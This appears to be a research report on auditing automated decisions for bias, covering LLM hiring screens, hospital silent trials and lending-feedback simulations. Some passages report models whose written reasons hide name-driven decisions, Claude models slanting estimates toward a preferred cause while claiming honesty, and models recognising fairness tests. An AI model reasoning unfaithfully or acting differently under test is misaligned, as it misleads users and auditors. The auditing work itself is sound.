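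The simple setting used 111 real CVs from IT workers. The name, pronouns and email address signalled race and sex, and the model answered yes or no on whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second stressed the legal consequences and ruled out discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them. The third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, such as unnecessary job requirements that might exclude protected groups. The fourth was several paragraphs long and warned that favouring people by race, in either direction, replaces one bias with another.

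The realistic setting kept these instructions and added a company's name, such as Meta or General Motors, and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some versions also told the model that more than 200 people had applied and that it should accept only candidates in roughly the top 10% of IT professionals.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose applicants with Black names than those with White names. The figures are averages over the four instructions, calculated from the published acceptance rates. A minus sign means the model chose applicants with White names more often. The last column shows the results of a correction described below, which the researchers tried only on the four models with publicly available weights.

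| Model | Simple setting | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 12% is an average of this kind. With a single instruction, the gap reached 15 points for Mistral. That result comes from 222 pairs, so even if every disagreement went the same way, the 95% range would be about 10 to 20 points.

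Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women. GPT-4o's gender gap averaged nearly 4 points even in the simple setting, so the instructions hadn't fully worked there either. Two of the instructions explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups, but the models still did so. With the fourth instruction and Meta's details, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 68% of applicants with Black names and 59% of those with White names. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

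Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision cut the average race gap to between 0 and 4 points, though this comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the top-10% rule raised the gap back to between 5 and 8 points. Even a small gap matters when few applicants are accepted. Under that rule and the third instruction, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of applicants with Black names and 6.3% of those with White names, a gap of only 6 points but a selection-rate ratio of 0.5.

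The realistic prompts may have widened the gaps partly by making the models reject more applicants. If a model accepts almost everyone, a name can't make much difference. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the simple setting and 40% with Meta's details. Among the four open models, the two whose acceptance rates fell most had the largest gaps. But GPT-4o was already rejecting a quarter of applicants in the simple setting, which left room for a race gap to appear, so the higher rejection rates are probably not the whole explanation. Either way, an employer that interviews one applicant in ten should test its system at that rate.

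These are results about models on sale in mid-2025, and only for IT jobs.

### Removing names and reading the explanations

Two obvious safeguards are to take names off the CVs and to read the model's reasons. Neither worked well.

Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included Meta's details, all four open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, by up to 7.6 points on average. A college also signals prestige and region, which weakens this as evidence about race. The researchers' best argument that the gap reflects race is that a correction aimed at race largely removed it.

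The researchers searched the models' written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4, using its longer reasoning mode, had changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed. None of that reasoning mentioned race or gender either. In one example, the model accepted Tamika Williams, writing that her military and government experience would transfer to the private sector. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, partly because of that experience.

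Some of those 63 reversals may have been chance, in which case there was no bias to mention. But chance would not consistently favour one group, and in this setting Black and female candidates had interview rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found something similar outside hiring. In its tests, models gave a numerical estimate that would decide whether a donation went to a good cause. Claude models often adjusted the estimate until the donation would go to the good cause, while writing that they were being honest.

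### Correcting the model from inside

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which each layer of the model updates. Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing, which treats race and sex as directions in the space of these numbers. For race, it works like this:

1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
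2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation so that a few large ones don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the race direction, u.
3. Find how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, m.
4. While the model reads a CV, move every activation v to that midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u$$

If the group averages along that direction are 2 and 6, for example, the midpoint is 4, so an activation at 5 moves back by 1 to 4 and is otherwise unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex.

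The correction brought the average race gaps in the table to within about half a point of zero. Across all the settings, the average gaps for race and sex stayed below 2.5 points, though with one instruction Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. The directions were found in invented scenarios, so it's encouraging that they also worked on real CVs, where an employer would need them to work.

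The correction also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, and raised the share of applicants Gemma-3 12B accepted from 54% to 67%. Closing the race gap can't explain the whole increase, because accepting White applicants at the same rate as Black applicants would have brought the total to only about 59%. The correction must have changed something else about how the model judged CVs. It also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer using GPT-4o or Claude over the internet would need the developer to apply it.

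### Why studies disagree about who benefits

*The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report by the UK's technology department (DSIT), describes a different kind of paired test, which the British company Coefficient Systems ran with money from a UK government programme. The team used a language model to write eight nearly identical CVs for each of four jobs and gave them names suggesting different ethnic groups and sexes. It then had each of nine models rank the CVs 200 times per job.

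The direction of bias depended on the job. One model favoured Black candidates and women for a human resources post, but Asian candidates and men for a senior software engineering post. Some of this could be noise. If a model ranked eight equal CVs at random, each would come first about 25 times in 200, and counts from 16 to 34 would be unremarkable. Across nine models and four jobs, a few results would look biased by chance. But the gender pattern fits a familiar stereotype, so chance seems unlikely to explain all of it. Karvonen and Marks found bias in the same direction throughout their tests, but they tested only one line of work.

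In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared language models with Match Score, a purpose-built hiring model sold by their employer, Eightfold. They used about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate with a job, removed the names, and counted candidates as selected if their score was at or above the model's median. Match Score's lowest selection-rate ratio between racial groups was 0.957, while the language models' ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. New York City's audit rule for hiring tools uses the same kind of ratio. Match Score also predicted hiring outcomes better than the language models did.

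GPT-4o selected 66% of Black applicants and 69% of White applicants in this study, whereas in the paired test it favoured Black applicants. Both results can be right. A selection-rate ratio includes the effects of differences in real applicants' experience and education, whether or not those differences are fair grounds for rejection. A paired test isolates the effect of the name, which Eightfold's data didn't contain. The comparison with Match Score also somewhat favours Match Score, which had learned from past hiring data, while the language models had only a prompt. If recruiters saw Match Scores when they chose whom to interview, the outcomes used to measure accuracy would also favour it.

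Results also depend on the type and age of the system. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of CV search tools, which match CVs to jobs by numerical similarity. The tools favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. Gao and colleagues tested 14 chatbot-style models, of which only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White and male names. The other 13, all from 2024 onwards, either showed no significant race gap or favoured Black names by up to 3 points, and most also favoured women.

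Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, in which developers teach models how to behave after they have learned from raw text, first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, though the study includes only one model from 2023. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) similarly suggests that mentioning a marginalised group may trigger the socially desirable answers that models learned in post-training.

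The format of the question might also change the direction of the bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on requests for charitable aid. The models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring and did not find it, though they allowed ties.

Tests that forbid ties can themselves produce apparent bias, because a model forced to choose between two equal CVs may pick whichever comes first. If it chose the first CV 72% of the time, and one group always came second, that group's selection-rate ratio would be 28/72, or 0.39. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found a spurious ratio of 0.39 in forced-choice tests, caused by format and position. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) addresses this by running each comparison twice with the order swapped and allowing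 ties.

### Results on newer models

Recent paired tests mostly find small gaps or none. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex in Gao and colleagues' test, but GLM-5.1, released a month later, favoured Black names by 1.6 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a gap that remained significant after they allowed for the number of comparisons. To check that the method could find bias, they planted artificial gaps in the triage results. The method measured a planted gap of 0.5 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.1 or less from zero.

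In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 real CVs against real job advertisements. Neither model's scores or rankings changed significantly with gender, ethnicity or region of origin. But both models' shortlists varied even when the CVs stayed the same. Over seven runs, an average of 30% of Luna's top-five shortlist and 18% of Sol's differed from a shortlist based on the average scores.

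This instability can easily be mistaken for bias. When the researchers added the line "Gender: Female" to CVs on Luna's shortlist, 37% of them dropped out of the top five, but adding "Gender: Male" had the same effect. A tester therefore needs to run the unchanged CVs several times to learn how much the results vary without any edits.

Noise can also hide a real bias. JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave almost the same scores every time, so the same test could detect effects of less than half a point out of 100. Luna's scores varied about eight times as much, so Luna could have biases as small as JEV's without the test detecting them.

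None of these studies repeats the careers-page text and top-10% rule on current models. Ul Haq and colleagues came closest, since choosing five people from a pool of 41 to 65 is about as strict as that rule. Their results are reassuring about large biases, at least for the two models they tested, but less so about how well the models judge candidates. On a separate set of CVs labelled as suitable or unsuitable, both models scored about 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

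### Agents that act over several steps

Employers can also screen applicants with agents, which are language models that carry out a series of actions, such as finding candidates, reading their CVs and deciding whom to contact. Small biases at each step could add up. Morla and colleagues tried to measure this with prompts that told the model to decide directly, reason first, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or ask for more information. In hiring, some combinations of model and prompt gave White male names the lowest scores, but the differences were at most about a third of the normal variation between runs.

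But each of those prompts was a single request, and no model used a tool or received the information it asked for. Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit decisions through a software function, as an agent would, and got the same results as with text. That was also a single step. Neither experiment tested an agent whose early choices determine which candidates it sees later.

A recruiter at the end of the process may not catch the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 people followed the recommendations of a moderately biased AI up to 90% of the time.

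### Whether models notice the test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a fairness test, the test will understate its bias. Tests of people have the same problem. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), an audit of human employers, cites evidence that employers discriminate less after repeatedly seeing unusual signals of identity.

Models can recognise these tests. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races, then showed them the request in a new session and asked what it was for. The models always identified it as a fairness test when choosing from a list, and did so 89% of the time when answering in their own words. They had ranked all four applicants equally every time. But they also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called those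 requests fairness tests just as often. The models may have ranked the applicants equally simply because the applications were equal.

The same doubt applies to Lukk's finding that racial gaps in charitable aid were three to four times larger when the test was disguised. When models divided $10,000 between claimants, the average gap was $36 if the appeals were identical and $121 if they described different situations. The gap could be smaller for identical appeals because the models recognized the test, or because identical appeals are an obvious reason to split the money equally.

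A study outside hiring gives more direct evidence that test-like wording can change a model's answers. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models to choose pronouns for people with particular physical features. The models used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt read more like a test or mentioned gender, though choosing a pronoun is very different from making a hiring decision. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before.

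Showing one CV at a time is probably the design least likely to reveal that the model is being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to describe such requests in their own words, none of the answers mentioned a fairness test, although many models picked that option from a list. Karvonen and Marks also showed one CV at a time, but their anti-bias instructions may have revealed the purpose. If so, the models favoured Black and female applicants even though they recognised the test.

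## Hospital prediction tools run silently before use

Hospitals can test a prediction tool in a silent trial, running it on the patients they already have while hiding its predictions from staff. Invented applicants work well enough for testing a CV screener, but a patient whose blood pressure and test results change by the hour is much harder to invent.

### How a silent trial works

*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-day silent trial of P-WIN in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The tool estimates the risk that a child will soon have a critical event, such as a cardiac arrest or the unplanned insertion of a breathing tube.

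The team connected P-WIN to the hospital's live records, and it drew 550 variables from them every 30 minutes. When a child's risk passed a preset threshold, P-WIN logged an alert on a research server but showed nothing on the ward's screens. *STEP* (2026), a paper on silent trials in pathology, specifies that the model must stay frozen during such a run. Otherwise the results would come from several different models.

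Testers also need to know what data the model had when it made each prediction. PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, logs the inputs, output, time and model version for each prediction, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). Without a record of the inputs, a tester who finds more missed cases in one group can't tell whether the model made errors on that group's data or never received it.

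Next, the testers establish what happened to each patient. This can be easy when the outcome is simply recorded, such as length of stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that a team at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London stored a model's length-of-stay predictions for 1,052 children's admissions, then compared them with the actual stays. Establishing the outcome is harder when it depends on a clinician's decision. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, but surgery also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. If doctors overlook a condition more often in one group, the records will make the tool's correct warnings about that group look like false alarms. A poor choice of outcome can do even more damage, as it did with a US algorithm that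 predicted patients' costs instead of their illness.

Finally, the testers compare error rates between groups. They should decide in advance which results would keep the tool out of use. Kwong and colleagues set their threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. They judged the model safe and useful for every subgroup because it caught more than 90% in each and correctly cleared more than half of the unobstructed kidneys. But their table shows that it cleared only 48% of the unobstructed kidneys in left-sided cases. The shortfall is trivial, but the team would have had to explain it if they had written down a limit beforehand. One postcode area had no obstructed kidneys, so the trial could not show how many the model would miss there.

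A stopping rule for bias might keep a tool switched off if its true positive rate in any large group is more than 10 percentage points below the overall rate, or if the group has too few cases to tell. PACS-AI uses a similar rule after launch. A model that breaches it goes back to silent testing, and the team withdraws the update if it can't resolve the problem.

### What live records show

A replay usually runs on records that already contain the results, but on a live ward results can arrive late or not at all. P-WIN's data requests sometimes failed, and the system then used the most recent data it had stored.

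*A global log for medical AI* (2025) analysed live logs from BEACON, a model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. The model's risk scores fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as laboratory results went out of date, even if the patient had not improved. Earlier offline research had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded times when key measurements were missing. If staff order fewer tests for one group of patients, a model like this could rate that group as at lower risk for that reason alone.

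Silent trials also expose differences between local patients and those in the training data, though the cause of a failure may not be obvious. When Kwong and colleagues' kidney model failed on new patients, most of the problem was the image file format. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61) and more often had an obstructed right kidney, but adjusting for age and affected side barely improved the model's score.

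Before the team fixed this, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed, so it caught 100% of true cases among both boys and girls. A bias check that looked only at missed cases would have shown no bias, even though the model was useless.

Thresholds also need local testing. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the new version of a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at four US health systems. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Each site had tuned the model to its own past patients, which may explain some of the difference. The tool was already sending alerts to staff, but a silent trial could have supplied the same figures.

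A shared threshold of 25 would catch more than 60% of cases at Emory and fewer than 60% at Michigan. Since 66% of Emory's patients were Black and 73% of Michigan's were White, a difference between hospitals would look like a difference between races in the combined figures. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* also found that the same model and threshold performed unevenly across three hospital sites and by sex, race and ethnicity.

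A silent trial can't show what staff will do with the output. Nurses might learn to ignore P-WIN's alerts, since only 4% came before a critical event, or they might respond faster for some children than for others. Later monitoring can't fully replace the silent results, because once staff act on alerts, a correct warning may prevent the event it predicted and then look like a false alarm.

### Whose emergencies P-WIN missed

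During the Philadelphia trial, 62 of 1,005 patients had a total of 99 critical events. P-WIN gave between 1 and 24 hours' warning of 73% of them, close to the 80% it had caught when run on records from 2021 and 2022. The unit's existing automated tool caught 39%. Staff, who name high-risk patients at a meeting every 12 hours, caught 23%, although they were looking for a wider range of dangers.

| Patients | Share of events P-WIN caught | 95% range |
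|---|---|---|
| Male | 72% | 60–83% |
| Female | 73% | 59–88% |
| White | 83% | 72–93% |
| Black | 57% | 33–81% |
| Other races | 69% | 50–85% |
| Hispanic | 77% | 59–95% |
| Not Hispanic | 72% | 61–82% |
| Private insurance | 76% | 63–87% |
| Medicaid (public insurance) | 71% | 58–83% |

Tweedy and colleagues write that P-WIN "exhibited fairness" because none of these differences was statistically significant. Yet P-WIN missed 43% of events among Black patients and 17% among White patients. The wide range for Black patients implies only about 20 events. With so few events, a significance test would fail to detect a real gap of this size about half the time.

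The gap could still be due to chance. Its P value was 0.07, and if there were no real differences, a team making five comparisons would have roughly a 30% chance of getting at least one P value that low. The significance test also assumes that events are independent, but some patients had several, so the uncertainty is probably larger than it appears. The paper says the numbers are too small for firm conclusions and recommends a longer trial, which fits the evidence better than the word "fairness" does. Detecting a gap this wide with the usual 80% power would require about 45 events in each group, which the unit would need six or seven months to collect.

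One possible cause is that Black patients tended to deteriorate sooner after arriving, which would have given P-WIN less data about them. The events P-WIN missed happened a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it caught. The team could easily check this explanation by comparing patients who had been in the unit for similar lengths of time.

P-WIN still caught 57% of events among Black patients, a much larger share than the staff caught overall. Using it might help Black patients while widening the gap between them and White patients. The hospital would also need the staff's results by race to judge this, just as Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' errors. It would need false alarms by race too, because the fairness tests covered only missed events.

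### What published trials measure

P-WIN's trial at least published its results by group. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues searched for silent trials from 2015 to 2025 in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026). They found 891 articles, of which 75 met their criteria. Those 75 came from 16 countries, according to *STEP*.

The trials overwhelmingly reported technical measures, such as how well the model ranked patients or what share of its flags were right. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians established on site, and some of those checks were much more thorough than others. This matters for bias because error rates by group are only as reliable as the outcomes used to calculate them. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov said some trials used measures that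 weren't clinically useful.

No formal guidelines exist for running a silent trial. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, call this phase "conceptually unsettled". Project CANAIRI, an international group led by the bioethicist Melissa McCradden, is trying to write guidelines. According to Health AI Partnership's *The CANAIRI in the coal mine*, the group is using a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds to find where they agree, and building a toolkit for hospitals.

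CANAIRI wants silent trials to cover more than accuracy, including how the tool fits into the hospital's work, what it costs and whether the community accepts it. McCradden and colleagues list local fairness checks among the uses of silent trials that hospitals neglect. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard" because many models that looked promising fail in it.

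McCradden would like hospitals to eventually be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool. This requirement would probably catch failures like the kidney model's. It would do less about bias unless hospitals also had to report results by group, because a hospital could otherwise comply by reporting one accuracy figure for all patients.

### Radiology products with missing results

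Evidence on tools already for sale has the same gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products. The studies were of many kinds, not specifically silent trials. Researchers described the patients by sex, age or race in 392 of them, but reported both the size of each group and the product's results for it in only 77. They did so for race or ethnicity in just eight. Recent studies were no more likely to report results by group, and manufacturer funding made no detectable difference.

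An overall figure says surprisingly little about a minority. If a product's true positive rate is S, and a group makes up a share x of the patients with the disease, the lowest possible rate for that group is

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This is the case in which every missed patient belongs to the group. A chest X-ray product in the review had an average true positive rate of 84%, and about 47% of the patients were women. If women were also 47% of those with disease, the product could have caught as few as 66% of cases among them. For a group making up 14% of cases, it could have missed everyone.

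Walston and colleagues also examined 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis detection and judged that 14 were probably too small to compare the sexes. They required 139 male and 139 female patients with tuberculosis, enough to estimate a true positive rate of 90% to within 5 percentage points for each sex.

That standard is lenient, because estimating each rate takes fewer people than detecting a difference between them. Detecting a true difference between 90% and 85% with 80% power would take nearly 700 tuberculosis patients of each sex. Only two of the 21 datasets were that large, judging by the published totals and assuming the disease was equally common in men and women.

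### Three biases in a model for predicting cardiac arrest

King's College London (2024) won a UK government grant to look for bias in CogStack Foresight, a model that reads the medical codes in a patient's record and predicts which will come next. Hospitals were piloting it to predict cardiac arrest. The researchers tested it on more than 10,000 patient records and, according to DSIT, found three kinds of bias:

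- **Statistical bias:** The model did worse for patients with short records, including younger patients with few other illnesses and people admitted as emergencies.
- **Model bias:** It relied too heavily on codes for symptoms, diagnoses and procedures, and neglected measurements such as blood tests and vital signs.
- **Structural bias:** The training data reflected hospitals' poorer record of identifying cardiac arrest in women, who were underrepresented as a result.

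The team designed a replacement called METHOD. Qian and Ibrahim (2025) explain in *METHOD* that the model converts each measurement into one of ten bands so that it can process blood tests alongside diagnoses. To interpret an event in the record, it mainly uses other events within a limited distance. Extra connections carry information from its early layers to its later ones. To address the bias against women, the team also linked METHOD to a map of clinical guidelines so that its predictions would not depend entirely on past diagnoses. DSIT reports that METHOD remained accurate for patients with short histories and that clinicians in a workshop agreed with the improved model about 90% of the time.

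The evidence for the correction is weaker than this suggests. Qian and Ibrahim compared METHOD with a different model, ETHOS, on a US hospital database, but the task was to predict a score for organ failure, not cardiac arrest. METHOD's performance barely changed with the length of the sequence it read. That is encouraging, but directly comparing patients with short and long records would give better evidence. The paper gives no results by sex.

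The model could still be biased against women despite the 90% agreement. If clinicians themselves are slower to recognise the danger in women, a model that agrees with them could repeat their mistakes. Qian and Ibrahim leave testing on new patients to future work. A silent trial could do this by comparing missed arrests in women and men, using resuscitation records instead of clinicians' opinions of the predictions.

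### Consent when care does not change

Ethics boards often allow silent trials without patients' consent because the trials don't change care. Philadelphia's board waived consent for P-WIN. The sepsis study also went ahead without consent, on the grounds that the research posed minimal risk.

But there are reasons to ask patients for consent besides possible harm to their care. *Protecting Data Privacy in the Age of AI-Enabled Ophthalmology* notes that ethics authorities in many countries don't require consent for research on old records stripped of names. Many patients support such research but think they should be asked first. The exemption fits silent trials less well, because they use live records and someone has to link each prediction to a patient's outcome.

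Patients may also object to the purpose of the trial. Of 44 families who answered a survey by Kwong and colleagues, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared that it would replace contact with the doctor. In Northern Ireland, people interviewed for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* disagreed about whether AI in care requires explicit consent. Some suggested that patients might not need to be told about the AI after the initial testing, which implies that they should be told during the testing.

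Requiring consent from every patient would weaken a test for bias. Some patients in intensive care can't give consent, and if one group refuses more often, the trial will have less data for checking whether the tool is biased against that group. A reasonable compromise is to tell patients about the trial, let them opt out, and report how many in each group do so. An ethics board should still review the plan, though *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* warns that boards lack an effective way to judge whether an AI's results are valid.

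### When the hidden tool spots a danger

P-WIN logged an alert before 8 of the 10 cardiac arrests in the Philadelphia trial. Staff had identified the danger at meetings in 5 of the 10 cases. The trial hid the alerts, so nobody on the ward could act on them.

Hospitals test prediction tools silently because nobody yet knows whether the tools are right. About 24 of every 25 P-WIN alerts did not precede a critical event, and acting on all of them would have meant many unnecessary checks on very sick children. Following Kwong and colleagues' first model would have sent every child for further investigation. Acting on the predictions would also change the outcomes the trial was meant to measure.

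That argument weakens as evidence builds up. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, which discusses AI that predicts suicide, suggests that a reliable and valid prediction may count as a foreseeable risk that calls for anything from a safety check to a formal assessment. By the same reasoning, a research team with good evidence that its tool works can't dismiss an alert just because the trial is still running.

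The trial plan should say who may look at the output and when. If researchers analyse predictions only in batches, they will usually learn of a danger too late to help. Anyone watching live needs a rule for contacting the doctor in charge. The rule could be fairly strict for a risk score, which is hard to verify, and looser for something a doctor can check directly, such as a possible tumour on a scan. The team should record every intervention and analyse those patients separately.

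An independent committee could also review the results partway through and end the silent phase early if the tool clearly outperformed current care, but stopping early may leave too little data to test for bias. P-WIN had clearly outperformed staff after 90 days, but the unit would have needed months more to find out whether the tool worked as well for Black children as for White ones. Several hospitals running the trial together would collect enough events sooner, though each would still have to check its own threshold.

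## Simulated populations used to test for bias that grows over time

In a silent trial nobody acts on the system's output, so the trial can't show what happens once decisions affect people. Refusing someone a loan can make them look riskier the next time they apply. Decisions also shape the data available for retraining. For example, police record more crime where they patrol. In both cases the system's output affects its later input, which creates a feedback loop. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that several loops can run at once, and that some begin when people deliberately change their behaviour to get a better decision.

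A test on one day's data can miss all of this, which is why simulation tests run for many rounds.

### Three rounds of lending

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 600. In the North neighbourhood, scores are spread evenly from 520 to 720, so the bank approves 60% of applicants. In the South, they are spread evenly from 500 to 700, so it approves 50%. Everyone applies once a year. A loan raises a borrower's score by 20 points on average, after allowing for defaults, and a refusal lowers it by 20. The bank's model also uses neighbourhood as a predictor. For simplicity, assume each year's retraining moves everyone's score by the average change in their neighbourhood.

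After the first round, the North's scores rise by 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 points, while the South's gains and losses cancel out. The North's approval rate increases to 62%, and the gap starts to widen.

Now change one assumption. Refused applicants spend the year paying off debts, and their scores rise by 40 points instead of falling by 20.

| Round | North / South approval rate, refusal costs 20 points | Gap | North / South approval rate, refused applicants gain 40 points | Gap |
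|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% / 50% | 10 | 60% / 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 62% / 50% | 12 | 74% / 65% | 9 |
| 3 | 64.4% / 50% | 14.4 | 86.6% / 78.5% | 8.1 |

Each round multiplies the gap by 1 + (L − R)/200, where L is the average change in score after a loan and R is the average change after a refusal. This factor is 1.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The gap widens whenever L is greater than R. A test in round 1 would find the same 10-point gap in both cases.

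### When a fairness rule backfires

A bank's lending decisions affect applicants' future credit scores, since a default damages the borrower's score. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models one round of this process. If repaying raises a score by 20 points and defaulting lowers it by 40, a loan raises an applicant's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default will lend only when that chance is above 80%, so its borrowers' scores rise on average. But if a rule requires equal approval rates across groups, the bank may have to lend to people in the lower-scoring group who have a 60% chance of repaying, and their scores would fall by an average of 4 points.

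Liu and colleagues proved that requiring a bank to have equal approval rates, or equal true positive rates, across groups can raise or lower the protected group's average score, depending on the values used in the model. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximised profit would never lower it. Their model assumes that a refusal has no effect on the applicant's score.

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a set of simulation tools that Google used to extend this lending model to many rounds. One finding was that two groups can have equal true positive rates in every round but unequal rates overall. Suppose a bank approves 50% of creditworthy applicants from each group in year one and 80% in year two. If group A has 100 creditworthy applicants in year one and 300 in year two, its overall rate is 72.5%. If group B has 300 and then 100, its rate is 57.5%.

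### How FairSense works

*FairSense*, developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, is for developers who don't know how people will respond to a system. The developer supplies the design choices to compare, a measure of fairness, and a model of the environment. The model consists of a dataset representing the population and a rule for how decisions change it. In the lending example, the rule draws changes in credit scores from a normal distribution, with separate distributions for approvals and refusals. If the developer is unsure of a number, such as how much a default lowers a score, *FairSense* tries several values.

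*FairSense* runs each combination of design choices and assumptions repeatedly, because chance makes every run different. It stops when the 95% margin of error is below 5% of the average result. The lending study needed only about nine runs per combination. More runs would reduce the random error but would not correct a wrong assumption about borrowers.

*FairSense* has two main measures of long-term unfairness: the average gap over a run minus the starting gap, and the largest gap minus the starting gap. In the example where a refusal deducts 20 points, they come to 2.1 and 4.4 percentage points. Both count only the increase, so a lender whose gap stays at 30 percentage points throughout scores zero. Anyone using these measures should therefore report the starting gap as well. Developers can also substitute other measures.

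Finally, a regression estimates how much of the variation in long-term unfairness each setting explains, alone or in combination with another, so developers can concentrate on the few settings that matter. They don't have to run every configuration to find them. For lending, 33 of the 768 configurations, chosen to include every pair of values, gave a similar ranking in 6 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

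### What FairSense found

The researchers tried *FairSense* on lending, on scores that warn US doctors about patients' risk of opioid addiction, and on software that predicts where crime will happen.

| | Lending | Opioid risk | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Total runs | 6,844 | 1,780 | 2,304 |
| Unfairness measure | Gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants | Gap in average risk score between men and women | Uneven allocation of police between districts |
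| Average change from start to finish | Up 3.2 points | From 0.25% to 2.86% | From 0.7% to 21.5% |
| Most influential setting | Lender's objective | Type of prediction model | Share of crimes discovered outside hotspots |
| Variation it explains | 77% | 97% | 69% |

In the opioid study, patients who got too small a prescription might visit more doctors, which raised their risk scores further. An XGBoost model amplified the gap between men and women much more than a neural network did. The score at which doctors cut prescriptions explained less than 1% of the variation, so a team would have been wrong to spend months debating it.

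In policing, the gap grew less when police discovered more of the crime outside the predicted hotspots. But allocating police more evenly also meant they discovered less crime in total.

The lending result is more surprising because unfairness grew less under a lender that maximised profit than under one that also equalised true positive rates. This may be partly because *FairSense* measures only how much the gap in approval rates grows, and profit-maximising lenders can start with a large gap.

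About 45% of the lending configurations had an average increase of more than 5%. The researchers chose which values to try and gave each equal weight, so this figure doesn't estimate a real bank's chance of such an increase. The rankings depend on those choices too. If the researchers had tried a wider range of default penalties, that setting would probably have explained more of the variation.

### What if refused applicants stop applying?

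The *FairSense* researchers did not check their simulations against real outcomes. They point out that this would require trying every configuration on real people, which would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. Instead, they compared their conclusions with earlier analyses, and their lending result agreed with that of Liu and colleagues. But the lending simulation based its dynamics on Liu and colleagues' work and used the same data, so the agreement is weak evidence about real borrowers.

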